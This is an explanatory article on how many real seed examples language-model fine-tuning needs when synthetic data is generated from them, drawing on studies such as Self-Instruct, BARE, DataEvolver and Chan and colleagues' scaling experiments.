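# Small seed datasets and synthetic training data: how many real examples language-model fine-tuning needs

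## What is a seed dataset, and how is it turned into training data?

A seed dataset, or seed set, is a small collection of real examples of a task that a language model uses to generate a larger collection of synthetic ones. Developers use seed sets when they have too few real examples to train a model on directly. A seed set could be a few dozen support emails that a company's staff have already sorted, or a set of exam questions with worked answers. A model called the generator, or teacher, takes some of the seeds as input and writes new questions, new answers or both. Developers then train a model called the student on the result. Sometimes the generator and the student are the same model.

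The training step is usually supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model on pairs of an input x and a desired output y. It adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y given x. This formula does not depend on who wrote the pair, so a generated pair can replace a human-written one, but the model also learns from a wrong generated answer exactly as it learns from a right one.

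Real examples are scarce for several reasons, and price is the easiest to measure. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that one human preference example (a person's verdict on which of two replies is better) costs about $1.30, a deliberately low figure that covers only the annotators' labour. Their synthetic examples cost between one and two cents each. But the gap depends a good deal on the model used. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers cost about £0.41 per example, while a self-hosted model would cost at most a quarter of a cent and GPT-5.2 Pro, a frontier commercial model, would cost about $0.36, close to the human price.

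Real examples can be hard to get even with enough money to pay for them. The same sentiment study notes that large-scale expert annotation is difficult because few experts are available. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), buyers of human data on mathematics or coding have to book it weeks ahead. In medicine, privacy rules and rare conditions reduce the supply further. For *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*, Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 630 notes by surgeons from 2013 to 2024 on cleft lip and palate patients, and only 62 of them described a first bone graft to the gum ridge.

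Seeds vary in what they contain. A seed may be a finished training pair, but Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, assume seeds that are questions without answers. For command-line agents, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) uses a problem description with an optional subject label and an optional reference solution. The solution helps to build the tests, and the agent never sees it. NVIDIA's *Seed Datasets*, the documentation of a data-generation tool, treats any row of a table as a seed. For example, a product's name, category and price go into a prompt, and the model writes a customer review.

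Such pipelines are now routine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says synthetic generation has "largely won" for instruction data, though people still supply many of the prompts, the hardest problems and the ground truth for evaluation. For example, *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* (July 2026) used the open model Qwen3-235B to write 75,000 hospital discharge letters from structured patient records, then fine-tuned a smaller medical model, MedGemma 27B, on them.

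### Self-Instruct: from 175 tasks to 52,445

Much of this work is modeled on *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3, a base model that had been pretrained on text but not trained further to follow instructions. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with one instruction and one worked instance, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Of the handwritten tasks, 25 were classification tasks, where the answer comes from a short list of labels.

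GPT-3 first wrote new instructions. Each prompt began with a request for a series of tasks, listed eight existing instructions as Task 1 to Task 8, and ended with "Task 9:" for the model to continue. Six of the eight came from the human-written seeds and two from instructions GPT-3 had produced in earlier rounds, a mix meant to promote diversity. GPT-3 then labeled each new instruction as classification or non-classification, using a second prompt with 31 of the seed instructions as examples.

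The sorting determined how GPT-3 wrote the instances in the next step. For most tasks, it wrote an input and then the output. On classification tasks, this order produced unbalanced data. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every example would have had the same label. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore had the model list the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each one. For the 75,000 discharge letters, the generator similarly started from the structured record (the output that the student must learn to extract) and wrote the letter to match.

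The last step was filtering. ROUGE-L is a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there was below 0.7. The researchers also removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, instances that repeated an input with a different output, and outputs that copied the input. A word-overlap filter stops near-copies but lets through instructions that ask for the same thing in different words.

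The process yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, or about 300 instructions per seed. Generation cost around $600, less than a cent per instance.

How good was the data? One of the researchers checked 200 instructions, with one instance of each:

| Question | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
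| Are all three valid? | 54% |

So GPT-3 was good at inventing tasks and much worse at solving them. The figures are rough because they come from one annotator and 200 cases (sampling error alone is about seven points either way on the last figure), and current models are far better than GPT-3. The ordering is more useful than the exact figures, because a model may well propose a reasonable question that it cannot answer, and a filter on word overlap does not check whether the answer is correct.

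Even so, when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the noisy data, its score on the SuperNI (Super-NaturalInstructions) benchmark rose from 6.8 to 39.9. The benchmark's test portion has 119 language tasks, and the score is ROUGE-L on a scale of 100. The first version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations and private user data, scored 40.8.

Part of that gain was easy to get, because untuned GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point. A model could improve a lot just by learning to give an answer and then stop. Training on 50,000 human-labelled instances from the benchmark's own training tasks did better, raising GPT-3's score to 49.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the data matching the benchmark's style and format. Training on both datasets together gave 51.6.

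To find out how much of the generated data was necessary, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes, starting with the 175 seeds alone. Human evaluators then rated the resulting models on 252 new instructions that users might give. Ratings improved steadily until the training set reached about 16,000 instructions and were almost flat after that. On SuperNI, the gains levelled off after only some hundreds of instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generated tasks were too unlike the benchmark's to help further. The early plateau also fits the earlier point about stopping, since a few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model the form of an answer.

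This curve is less informative than it seems for a developer with little real data, because Wang and colleagues varied the amount of generated data but kept the seed set at 175. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether 50 seeds would have done as well, or whether 1,000 would have raised the plateau.

### Three things to do with one seed question

Self-Instruct generates new tasks, but a developer who already has a task wants more examples of it. Chan and colleagues group the ways to make them into three operations: answer augmentation, question rephrasing and new-question generation. A small arithmetic problem from *CPU-ARC* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026), a paper about reusing models' reasoning, shows the difference. The paper presents the problem alongside a reworded version and one with different numbers.

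The seed is the question "How many positive whole-number divisors does 196 have?" The standard solution is to factorise the number into primes, add one to each exponent and multiply the results. Since 196 = 2² × 7², the answer is (2 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 9.

Answer augmentation keeps the question the same and generates several answers to it. One answer might use the factorisation, while another might list the divisors 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 28, 49, 98 and 196 and count them. The student is then trained on different ways of reaching the same result. To get this variety, Chan and colleagues prompt the teacher to reason step by step and sample at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes the model's word choices partly random.

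Question rephrasing changes a question's wording but keeps its answer. For example, a rephrased question might read, "Find how many positive integers evenly divide 196." The generator then writes a solution to the rephrased question, or the developer reuses the seed's solution if there is one.

New-question generation changes the answer as well as the question. If the question asks for the number of divisors of 144 instead, the answer becomes 5 × 3 = 15, because 144 = 2⁴ × 3². The new question can also differ from the seed by more than a number. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a seed about how often the Earth rotates in a day leads to a question about how often the Moon rotates while it orbits the Earth twice.

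The three operations can introduce different errors. If the developer knows that the seed's answer is 9, a simple check can discard every generated solution that ends in another number. This is called rejection sampling, and it works for new answers and for faithful rewordings. A careless rewording can change the problem and make the old answer wrong. A new question has no known answer, so the developer must trust the generator or find another test, such as running a program. Chan and colleagues had the model verify that each new question was answerable and in the right format, which is a weaker check than comparing a solution with a known answer.

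These operations also differ in how many model queries they need. A new answer takes one query, while a rephrased or new question takes two, one for the question and one for the answer. Chan and colleagues varied the number of queries and the number of seeds, and found that the most effective operation depends on the budget ratio, which is the number of queries divided by the number of seeds.

### Distillation and self-generation

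In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a different and usually stronger model, called the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the term originally meant training the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible next words at each position in a text. A simplified version from 2016 takes one complete output û from the teacher for a prompt s and minimises −log p(û | s), where p is the student's probability. This is the supervised fine-tuning loss from the start of this section, with the teacher's text in place of a person's. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers is therefore distillation in a fairly exact sense.

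In self-generation, a model trains on data written by itself or by a model no stronger than it is. Self-Instruct, the classic example, used GPT-3 to generate data and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on that data.

Wang and colleagues also compared the two directly. They kept the generated instructions and inputs and had a stronger model, the third version of InstructGPT, rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 fine-tuned on this version did 10% better in the human evaluation than GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own outputs, which is not surprising given that only 58% of those outputs had passed the audit. The same 175 seed tasks led to a better fine-tuned model when a stronger model wrote the outputs, so saying that some number of real examples is "enough" means little without specifying which model generated the rest of the data.

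*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines self-improvement as a repeated learning loop that runs without continuing human annotation. "Self" refers to this automation, and the definition explicitly allows teacher models and separate verifiers inside the loop. A method called self-improvement may therefore be distillation under the definitions above.

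Some pipelines use one model to write the inputs and another to write the answers. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026), one version of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 generates new inputs from a few real demonstrations. Another version, the teacher, has already been fine-tuned on the available real examples and supplies the answers. The student model trains first on this synthetic data, then on the real inputs with the teacher's guidance. The paper finds that distillation helps most when training data is scarce, and less as the amount of data grows.

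### Three meanings of "sample efficiency"

In work on synthetic data, "sample efficiency" can refer to at least three quantities, and a pipeline may do well on one and badly on another.

The number of seeds needed is how many real examples a pipeline must have before its student reaches some target score. It can be very small, and some pipelines start with almost none. The number of generated examples needed from a given seed set is a separate quantity, which the Self-Instruct size curve measures. A method could need only ten seeds and still need 50,000 generated examples, which would take little expert time but more computing.

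The remaining quantity is the exchange rate: how many synthetic examples give the same gain as one more real example. Let A(r, s) be the student's score after training on r real and s synthetic examples. The exchange rate at that point is the number k for which

A(r, s + k) = A(r + 1, s).

In this form, the rate depends on the developer's starting point. If scores have stopped rising with s, there may be no k that satisfies the equation, however cheap the generated examples are.

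It is easy to confuse the exchange rate with the ratio of prices. For chat data, the figures from Banerjee and colleagues work out at roughly 130 synthetic examples for the price of one human example. Synthetic data is then the better purchase as long as k stays below 130. In their experiments it looked like a bargain at first, and most of the gain from synthetic data arrived within the first few hundred dollars. Then the scores levelled off. Human data cost far more to get going but kept improving the models, and at $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models on the chat task. (These are preference data, used for fine-tuning and then for a further stage of training on pairs of better and worse replies, so the numbers may not carry over to ordinary question-answer pairs.)

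The number of "seeds" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the number in the pool or the number included in any one prompt to the generator. Self-Instruct had 175 seed tasks in its pool and included six in each prompt for writing instructions, along with two generated instructions. There are about 37 billion ways to choose six tasks from 175, so these prompts almost never repeated a selection. To generate the instances, however, Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of seed tasks as examples, and they note that this limited how many instances they obtained per task.

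NVIDIA's tool usually uses one seed row per prompt. Generating 10,000 records from 1,000 rows therefore uses each row about ten times, and NVIDIA advises users to consider whether that much reuse suits their purpose. Red Hat's *Creating skills and knowledge YAML files*, the manual for another commercial tool, requires at least five question-and-answer pairs in each file of source knowledge, and a project may have many files.

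The example prompt that Cox and colleagues print has room for three real surgical notes. A senior surgeon informally reviewed ten generated notes for each type of operation, without a scoring scheme. The generated notes seemed to reflect the dictation style of the surgeon whose notes had served as examples, especially in the amount of anatomical detail. A prompt with three notes by one surgeon gives a model little evidence of how others write, and more notes by the same surgeon would not help much. A larger pool of examples adds variety only if the examples differ and the prompts rotate through them. A developer who has eight seeds and puts all eight into every prompt can vary the outputs only by shuffling the seeds or relying on random sampling.

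## How few real examples are enough to start?

Three real examples have been enough in some experiments, while in others the student model did clearly better with a hundred or more. The numbers differ because seed examples serve several purposes in a prompt, and some purposes require many more examples than others.

### What seeds do in a prompt

Seed examples show the generator the task, the format to use, and how hard and varied the new examples should be. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) prints a typical prompt in full. It tells the model to study a few demonstrations, infer their style, answer format and level of reasoning, and then write similar examples without copying them.

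In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) used three seeds to generate problems like those in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. One seed is about Alice exchanging quarters for nickels, another is about the adults and children in a church, and the third is about a record for eating hot dogs. Each solution takes a few steps of arithmetic and ends with four hash marks and a number.

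A handful of seeds is enough to convey the format and the task because these are the same in every example. If three seeds end in four hash marks, a fourth would too. When developers also write these rules down, the number of seeds matters even less. In a test with a set of 16 seeds, *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) reports that the number of seeds in the prompt had little effect on dataset quality when a written schema guided the generation. The output was test questions for evaluating models, so the result may not carry over fully to training data. Conveying the range of difficulty probably takes a few more seeds, since each example shows only one level.

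Variety is another matter. Alice, the church and the hot dogs give a model no hint of train timetables or recipes. Suppose that a task has m kinds of case, all equally common. A set of r randomly chosen seeds then contains, on average, this share of them:

1 − (1 − 1/m)^r

With 50 equally common kinds of problem, 3 seeds cover about 6% of the kinds and 100 seeds cover about 87%. In real tasks some kinds are rarer than others, and the rare ones take even more seeds to appear. But the formula counts only the kinds the seeds contribute. A generator that saw huge numbers of word problems in pretraining could supply kinds the seeds lack, such as problems about trains or recipes, and the number of seeds a pipeline needs depends largely on whether it does.

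### Instruction-tuned generators repeat themselves

Most pipelines generate synthetic data with an instruction-tuned model, and the training that makes such a model helpful also makes its outputs more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied this effect in 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from every stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The finished Instruct version kept 34% of the base model's diversity, and the Think version, which reasons before it answers, kept 38%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%, so most of the loss seems to come from the supervised fine-tuning and preference training that models usually go through.

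Some of this loss of diversity is harmless, because a better model makes fewer kinds of mistakes. But on an instruction-following test, 83% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs. They also found that vocabulary stayed varied while meanings became more alike. A word-overlap filter like Self-Instruct's would mostly miss this convergence.

The same thing happens in generated datasets. In *EPSVec* (2026), film reviews by instruction-tuned models opened in far fewer distinct ways than real reviews, and the share of new openings fell quickly as the models wrote more. The reviews were also too easy to classify, with little of the mixed feeling that people express about films. Using a larger generator doesn't fix this, since the stories of instruction-tuned models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) generally became less varied as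 the models grew.

Zhu and colleagues put three seeds in the prompt and had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B each write hundreds of examples. They converted every example into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. Higher values mean that the examples are more alike.

| Task | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
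| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.421 | 0.313 |
| Spam and legitimate emails | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.256 | 0.162 |
| Predicting the output of code tests | 0.389 | 0.468 |

The base model's outputs were more varied on three of the four tasks, even though the researchers sampled it at a lower temperature. On the coding task, it copied phrases from the seeds.

Base models follow instructions poorly. When GPT-4o had to pick out a synthetic medical question placed among three real ones, it failed 73% of the time when the instruction-tuned Llama had generated the question, but only 31% of the time when the base model had. The difference can be much larger in a specialised field. *Think Less, Label Better* (2025) reports that in a telecommunications pipeline, the "generation ratio" (apparently the share of attempts that yield a usable example) was 76.9% for an instruction-tuned model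 and 3.4% for a base model. A pipeline that combined the two reached 33.6%.

### BARE: a base model drafts, an instruction-tuned model corrects

BARE (Base-Refine) also combines a base model with an instruction-tuned model. Given three seed examples, the base model continues the text with a new one. The instruction-tuned model is then prompted to edit each draft, correcting errors and removing ambiguity while keeping the theme.

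The base model drafted a problem about 45 students and buses that hold 23 each. In its solution, the school rented one bus and put the other 22 students in its van, which the question didn't mention. The instruction-tuned model added a condition that the school has no van and changed the answer to two buses. Across the GSM8K-style dataset, this editing barely changed the variety of the problems (average similarity went from 0.313 to 0.305), while the share that GPT-4o could not distinguish from real ones rose from 44% to 54%.

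Zhu and colleagues tested how useful the data was by fine-tuning a small student model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on 1,000 examples from each source and evaluating it on 500 GSM8K problems. All the synthetic data came from the same three seeds.

| Source of the 1,000 examples | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 21.8% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 17.8% |
| Llama 70B, base | 22.4% |
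| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Real GSM8K training problems | 26.6% |
| BARE, with Llama 70B as editor | 29.8% |
| BARE, with GPT-4o as editor | 35.8% |

With three seeds, the standard method produced data that was worse than no data. Another table in the paper gives 22.4% for what looks like the same instruction-tuned dataset, which would suggest the data was useless rather than harmful. In either case, it would not have been worth generating.

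Zhu and colleagues tested how much the base model contributes to BARE's advantage by replacing its drafts with drafts by the instruction-tuned Llama and keeping the editing step. Accuracy fell from 29.8% to 25.4% with Llama as editor, and from 35.8% to 30.8% with GPT-4o. They conclude that the base model is a key reason for BARE's success. Both comparisons favour it, but a gap of four or five points on 500 questions is close to what chance could produce. The editing seems to matter at least as much, since GPT-4o's edits turned even repetitive drafts into useful training data.

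Other ways of getting more varied problems from GPT-4o helped little. The student reached 17% when GPT-4o had to make each problem different from the previous ones, and 25% when GPT-4o wrote several problems in one response. The student reached 33% with BARE, which used GPT-4o as the editor and a base model of only 8 billion parameters.

In the table, the student learned less from a thousand real problems than from a thousand synthetic ones generated from just three examples. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a similar result with different models. Newer OpenAI models wrote one synthetic problem for each problem in the GSM8K training set, and two Llama students, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, both learned more from the synthetic set than from the original. A GPT-5 model wrote step-by-step solutions for the synthetic problems, so the students may have gained from better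 worked answers rather than better questions.

GSM8K is also an easy case. The benchmark has been public since 2021, and Llama 3.1 was very likely pretrained on many similar problems. The three seeds may have done little more than elicit an ability the model already had. A hospital that wants examples of its in-house coding scheme can't count on the model having been trained on anything similar.

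BARE's lead was less consistent on other tasks. With Llama 70B as editor, it beat the instruction-tuned model on medical questions (79% against 73%), roughly tied on general-knowledge questions (54% against 55%) and coding (25.6% against 26.0%), and lost on spam detection (0.77 against 0.85 in F1 score, which combines precision and recall). A stronger editor helped on three of these four tasks but made the medical data much worse. BARE also requires a base model, but companies that sell access to their models usually offer only the instruction-tuned versions.

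### From 3 seeds to 3,000

Zhu and colleagues then enlarged the seed set in steps to 3,000. They always generated 1,000 problems and drew three seeds at random for each prompt. (Some pipelines choose more deliberately. The prompts in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) combine five sampled seeds with one question selected for the student.)

| Seed set | Instruction-tuned only | BARE |
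|---|---|---|
| 3 seeds | 17.8% | 29.8% |
| 2nd size | 28.4% | 33.0% |
| 3rd size | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 4th size | 32.0% | 30.6% |
| 5th size | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| 6th size | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| 3,000 seeds | 33.4% | 33.4% |

The chart behind these figures does not label the sizes in between, but seven points would fit the steps 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. Zhu and colleagues say the two methods converged at around 100 seeds, which would be the fourth point.

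BARE shows no clear trend, given an uncertainty of about four points either way on each score. The instruction-tuned generator improved a lot, mostly at the first increase in seeds. This makes sense given the number of possible prompts. With three seeds, all 1,000 prompts contained the same three examples. Ten seeds allow 120 different trios, and 100 seeds allow 161,700. So 100 is a cautious figure for this task, and a developer with 10 to 30 seeds would probably get most of the benefit.

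Zhu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the number of seeds matters or their proportion to the generated data, because their 100 seeds were also 10% of the 1,000 generated problems. A developer who wants 50,000 examples would need 100 seeds if the threshold is a fixed number, but 5,000 if it is a proportion. A fixed number would make sense if seeds mainly show the generator how varied the task is, and a proportion would make sense if each seed becomes less useful the more it is reused.

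A different prompt can make seeds matter more. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, GPT-4.1 received one seed at a time and wrote close structural variants of it. The seed sets ranged from 0.1% to 10% of the GSM8K training problems (roughly 7 to 750), while the amount of generated data stayed nearly constant. More seeds gave more diverse datasets, and the diversity scores of the seven datasets correlated with the accuracy of the student models trained on them (r = 0.973). This correlation can't show that diversity caused the higher accuracy, because there are only seven points and diversity rose with the number of seeds. Still, a generator limited to rewriting seeds depends on them for nearly all of its variety.

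### Fewer seeds when the content comes from elsewhere

Some developers have few finished examples but plenty of raw material, such as old records or product descriptions. That material can supply the variety, so the seed examples only have to show what a good example looks like.

In *DataEvolver*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a few seed examples to turn raw records into training data. A language model compares the seeds with a sample of the raw records and describes the required fields, formatting rules, quality criteria and difficulty of the target data. The system then assembles a chain of processing steps, tries it on a small batch, compares the results with the seeds and revises the chain before processing the full set of up to 5,000 raw records. Deng and colleagues ran the main experiments with 20 hand-made seeds per task and repeated them with 5. Both times,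 they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,000 examples.

| Benchmark | Raw data | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 39.4 | 51.4 | 52.5 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 86.2 | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 87.2 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 89.4 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 52.3 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Spider (database queries) | 61.9 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
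| BIRD (database queries) | 43.2 | 51.7 | 52.9 |

On average, processing with 20 seeds gained 9.4 points over the raw data, and processing with 5 kept almost nine tenths of that gain, at 8.3 points. The largest drop was on MATH, where the score fell to 65.0 with 5 seeds. The choice of seeds probably doesn't fully explain this drop, because when Deng and colleagues tried three different sets of 20, MATH scores ranged only from 66.1 to 67.7. MATH covers a wide range of subjects and levels, and five examples may be too few to convey that range. The seeds did not need to come from the benchmark itself, since the student still scored 66.8 on MATH with 20 seeds from GSM8K.

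These results provide little evidence about a developer who has only 5 examples, because DataEvolver uses its seeds as a specification and also has thousands of real records.

An older experiment used a corpus that was only loosely related to the task. Divekar and Durrett (2024), in *SYNTHESIZRR*, used each seed as a search query to retrieve dozens of documents, and the generator, Llama 2 13B, rewrote every document as an example with the seed's label. A neutral news article could become a politically biased one, for instance, and a product description could become a customer review. The full seed sets had 50 real examples per class, or 100 per class for tasks with two classes. To simulate scarcer data, the researchers kept only 5 or 15 per class, or none, and had the generator write a substitute seed set first. These are the results for a small classifier, DeBERTa, averaged over six tasks:

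| Real examples | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|
| None | 69.0% |
| 5 per class | 74.2% |
| 15 per class | 73.4% |
| 50 or 100 per class | 81.4% |

Five examples per class were clearly better than none, but 15 were no better than five. In both cases the generator wrote the seed set for the later steps, so the generator's repetitiveness affected the data from the start. Divekar and Durrett also suspect that the invented seeds did not resemble real examples closely enough.

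In the same paper, a classifier trained directly on the full seed sets, with no synthetic data, reached 80.3%. Retrieving and rewriting added only about one point. Llama 2 13B is a weak generator by current standards, and a better one might add more, but anyone with 50 examples per class should try training on them before building a pipeline.

The same number of examples per class can also mean different totals. Five per class is 10 examples for a task with two classes and 115 for the product-category task, which has 23 classes.

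### Broad tasks need seeds for every part

The experiments so far each concern one fairly narrow task. A few seed examples can't specify what a general assistant should do, because it has to handle so many different tasks.

*LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) arranges tasks in a taxonomy, a tree of subjects and skills that branches into narrower tasks. Each new task, or leaf, comes with one to three handwritten examples. The generator, Mixtral, works through the leaves one at a time, so each prompt contains examples of a single task, whereas Self-Instruct mixed random picks from its 175 seeds. Sudalairaj and colleagues argue that a random mix amounts to an average of the whole pool, which steers the generator toward the most typical tasks and away from unusual ones.

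The taxonomy yielded 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on them scored 7.66 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. The best earlier model with the same base scored 7.34.

The number of seed examples in this design grows with the breadth of the task. At one to three per leaf, a taxonomy with 1,000 leaves would need 1,000 to 3,000 handwritten examples. Sudalairaj and colleagues mention "numerous" leaves without giving a count. They also did not vary the number of examples per leaf, so their result shows that one to three can work but leaves open whether more would help. Beyond the handwritten examples, LAB used public datasets for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and documents such as textbooks and manuals for the leaves on factual knowledge.

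Data for agents, which use software tools over many steps, also fits this pattern. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) started from 76 office tasks that each involve one application and generated 30,000 examples aimed at tasks that span several. Its other seed sets had 668 and about 5,000 examples, but they belong to different datasets, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of seed size. Each seed also records a whole session with many actions, and the prompt included the complete specification of the tools, so 76 of these seeds provide a good deal more information than 76 word problems.

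### Starting with no examples at all

Some methods use no seeds, and something else then has to do their jobs.

Magpie, a method from 2024, uses no seed examples and relies on what the generator already tends to write. An instruction-tuned chat model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model continues with the sort of request that users tend to make and then answers it. This is a cheap way to get general instruction data, but the developer has little control over the task.

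A taxonomy gives more control. Sudalairaj and colleagues describe GLAN, another method from 2024, in which people curate a taxonomy and GPT-4 writes the data from it. They note that this approach can't produce sound data on subjects the generator never learned, which is why LAB adds documents.

Persona prompting asks the model to write as a different invented person each time. Zhu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, keeping their three seed examples in the prompt. On maths problems, the personas reduced the average similarity from 0.427 to 0.308, about the level of a base model. The student's accuracy rose only from 22% to 24%. Most of the new variety was in the flavour text around the problems, and the mathematics stayed much the same. On emails, the personas did not increase variety.

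A corpus can supply real content even if it contains no finished examples. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary text, including wikiHow articles, into records of tool use. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 of these records. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a related method in which a model rewrites real records one by one to remove unwanted content. The rewritten set was slightly more diverse than the original and far more diverse than a set of conversations a model had made up freely.

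For tool use, a program can even generate the tasks. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) describes RandomWorld, a system that creates artificial tools and problems that require them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on this data set new records on two measures of a tool-use benchmark, and performance rose with the number of examples.

Seedless methods work best for general abilities. A generator can produce ordinary questions for training a chatbot without seeing examples first, but a company's rule for which complaints count as urgent exists only in the company's own examples or its staff's knowledge.

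### How many to collect first

For one narrow and familiar task, the experiments support starting with 3 to about 100 seeds. Using 3 to 20 has worked when a base model or a stock of raw records supplied the variety. An instruction-tuned generator used alone needs more, and on GSM8K it had caught up by about 100 seeds.

Unfamiliar tasks need more real examples. Divekar and Durrett also tested ordinary prompting without a corpus, with either no examples or 32 in each prompt. On the sentiment of product reviews, a familiar task for language models, the examples raised the student's accuracy from 81% to 91%. On sorting Indian news headlines into ten topics, they raised it from 32% to 74%. The generator could write news without examples, but it evidently matched the news poorly to the topics. When local convention determines the boundaries between labels, 50 examples per class is a safer target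 than 5.

A model that must handle several kinds of task needs several times as many real examples as a model that handles one. A developer whose support emails fall into 12 types should count the seed examples of each type to make sure none is missing, because 100 emails drawn at random could easily include 60 password resets and no refund disputes.

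## How much synthetic data can a seed set of a given size support?

How much synthetic data a seed set can support depends heavily on what the generator does with the seeds. Chan and colleagues started with 100 maths questions. A student model trained on new answers to those questions stopped improving after about 25,000 examples, but one trained on new questions generated from the same seeds was still improving at 100,000.

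Chan and colleagues' study dates from October 2024, and its main student model, Llama 2 7B Chat, was already old then. But the experiment is unusually complete because it varied both the number of seeds and the amount of generated data, for three generation methods and three tasks. Self-Instruct varied only the amount of generated data and kept its 175 seeds, while the BARE experiment varied only the number of seeds and kept the amount of generated data at 1,000 examples.

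### Nine seed sets and 189 students

The tasks were GSM8K, Spider (database queries) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). For each task, the researchers made seed sets of 100 questions, 1,000 questions and the full training set (7,500 for GSM8K, 7,000 for Spider and 3,000 for ARC-Challenge). They used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to expand each seed set by three methods (answer augmentation, question rephrasing and new-question generation), at seven data volumes from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fine-tuned a separate student model for each of the 189 combinations of task, seed size, method and data volume.

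The seeds contained only questions, so the teacher model generated all the answers. Before fine-tuning, the student scored 15.0% on GSM8K, 23.7% on Spider and 47.6% on ARC-Challenge, while the teacher scored 94.6%, 77.3% and 93.9%. Chan and colleagues wanted a wide gap so that differences between the methods would be visible. A current small model would start far higher and have less to gain, so the comparisons between methods are more useful today than the scores.

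Each test had about 1,000 questions, so each score is uncertain by about three points either way. Each task also had only one seed set of each size, so a lucky or unlucky draw of 100 questions would affect a whole row of results.

### What 100 seeds could support

These are the student's scores, in per cent, with 100 seeds:

| Task and method | 1,000 examples | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
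|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, new answers | 25.9 | 27.7 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 32.1 |
| GSM8K, rephrased questions | 27.5 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 41.2 | 41.7 |
| GSM8K, new questions | 26.8 | 33.0 | 37.8 | 40.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 53.5 |
| Spider, new answers | 38.5 | 43.9 | 47.7 | 49.3 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 40.7 |
| Spider, rephrased questions | 40.3 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 55.2 | 52.4 |
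| Spider, new questions | 38.1 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 65.7 | 68.7 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, new answers | 61.5 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 61.7 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, rephrased questions | 61.4 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 62.5 | 61.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, new questions | 62.5 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 73.1 |

New answers stopped helping first. On GSM8K, most of the gain came by 5,000 examples, or 50 answers per seed, and the later dip from 34.2% to 32.1% is small enough to be chance. On Spider, the student lost almost nine points between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, which is too large a drop to be chance, and ended up about where it had been with 1,000 to 2,500. On ARC-Challenge, scores peaked at 5,000 examples and then fell by about five points.

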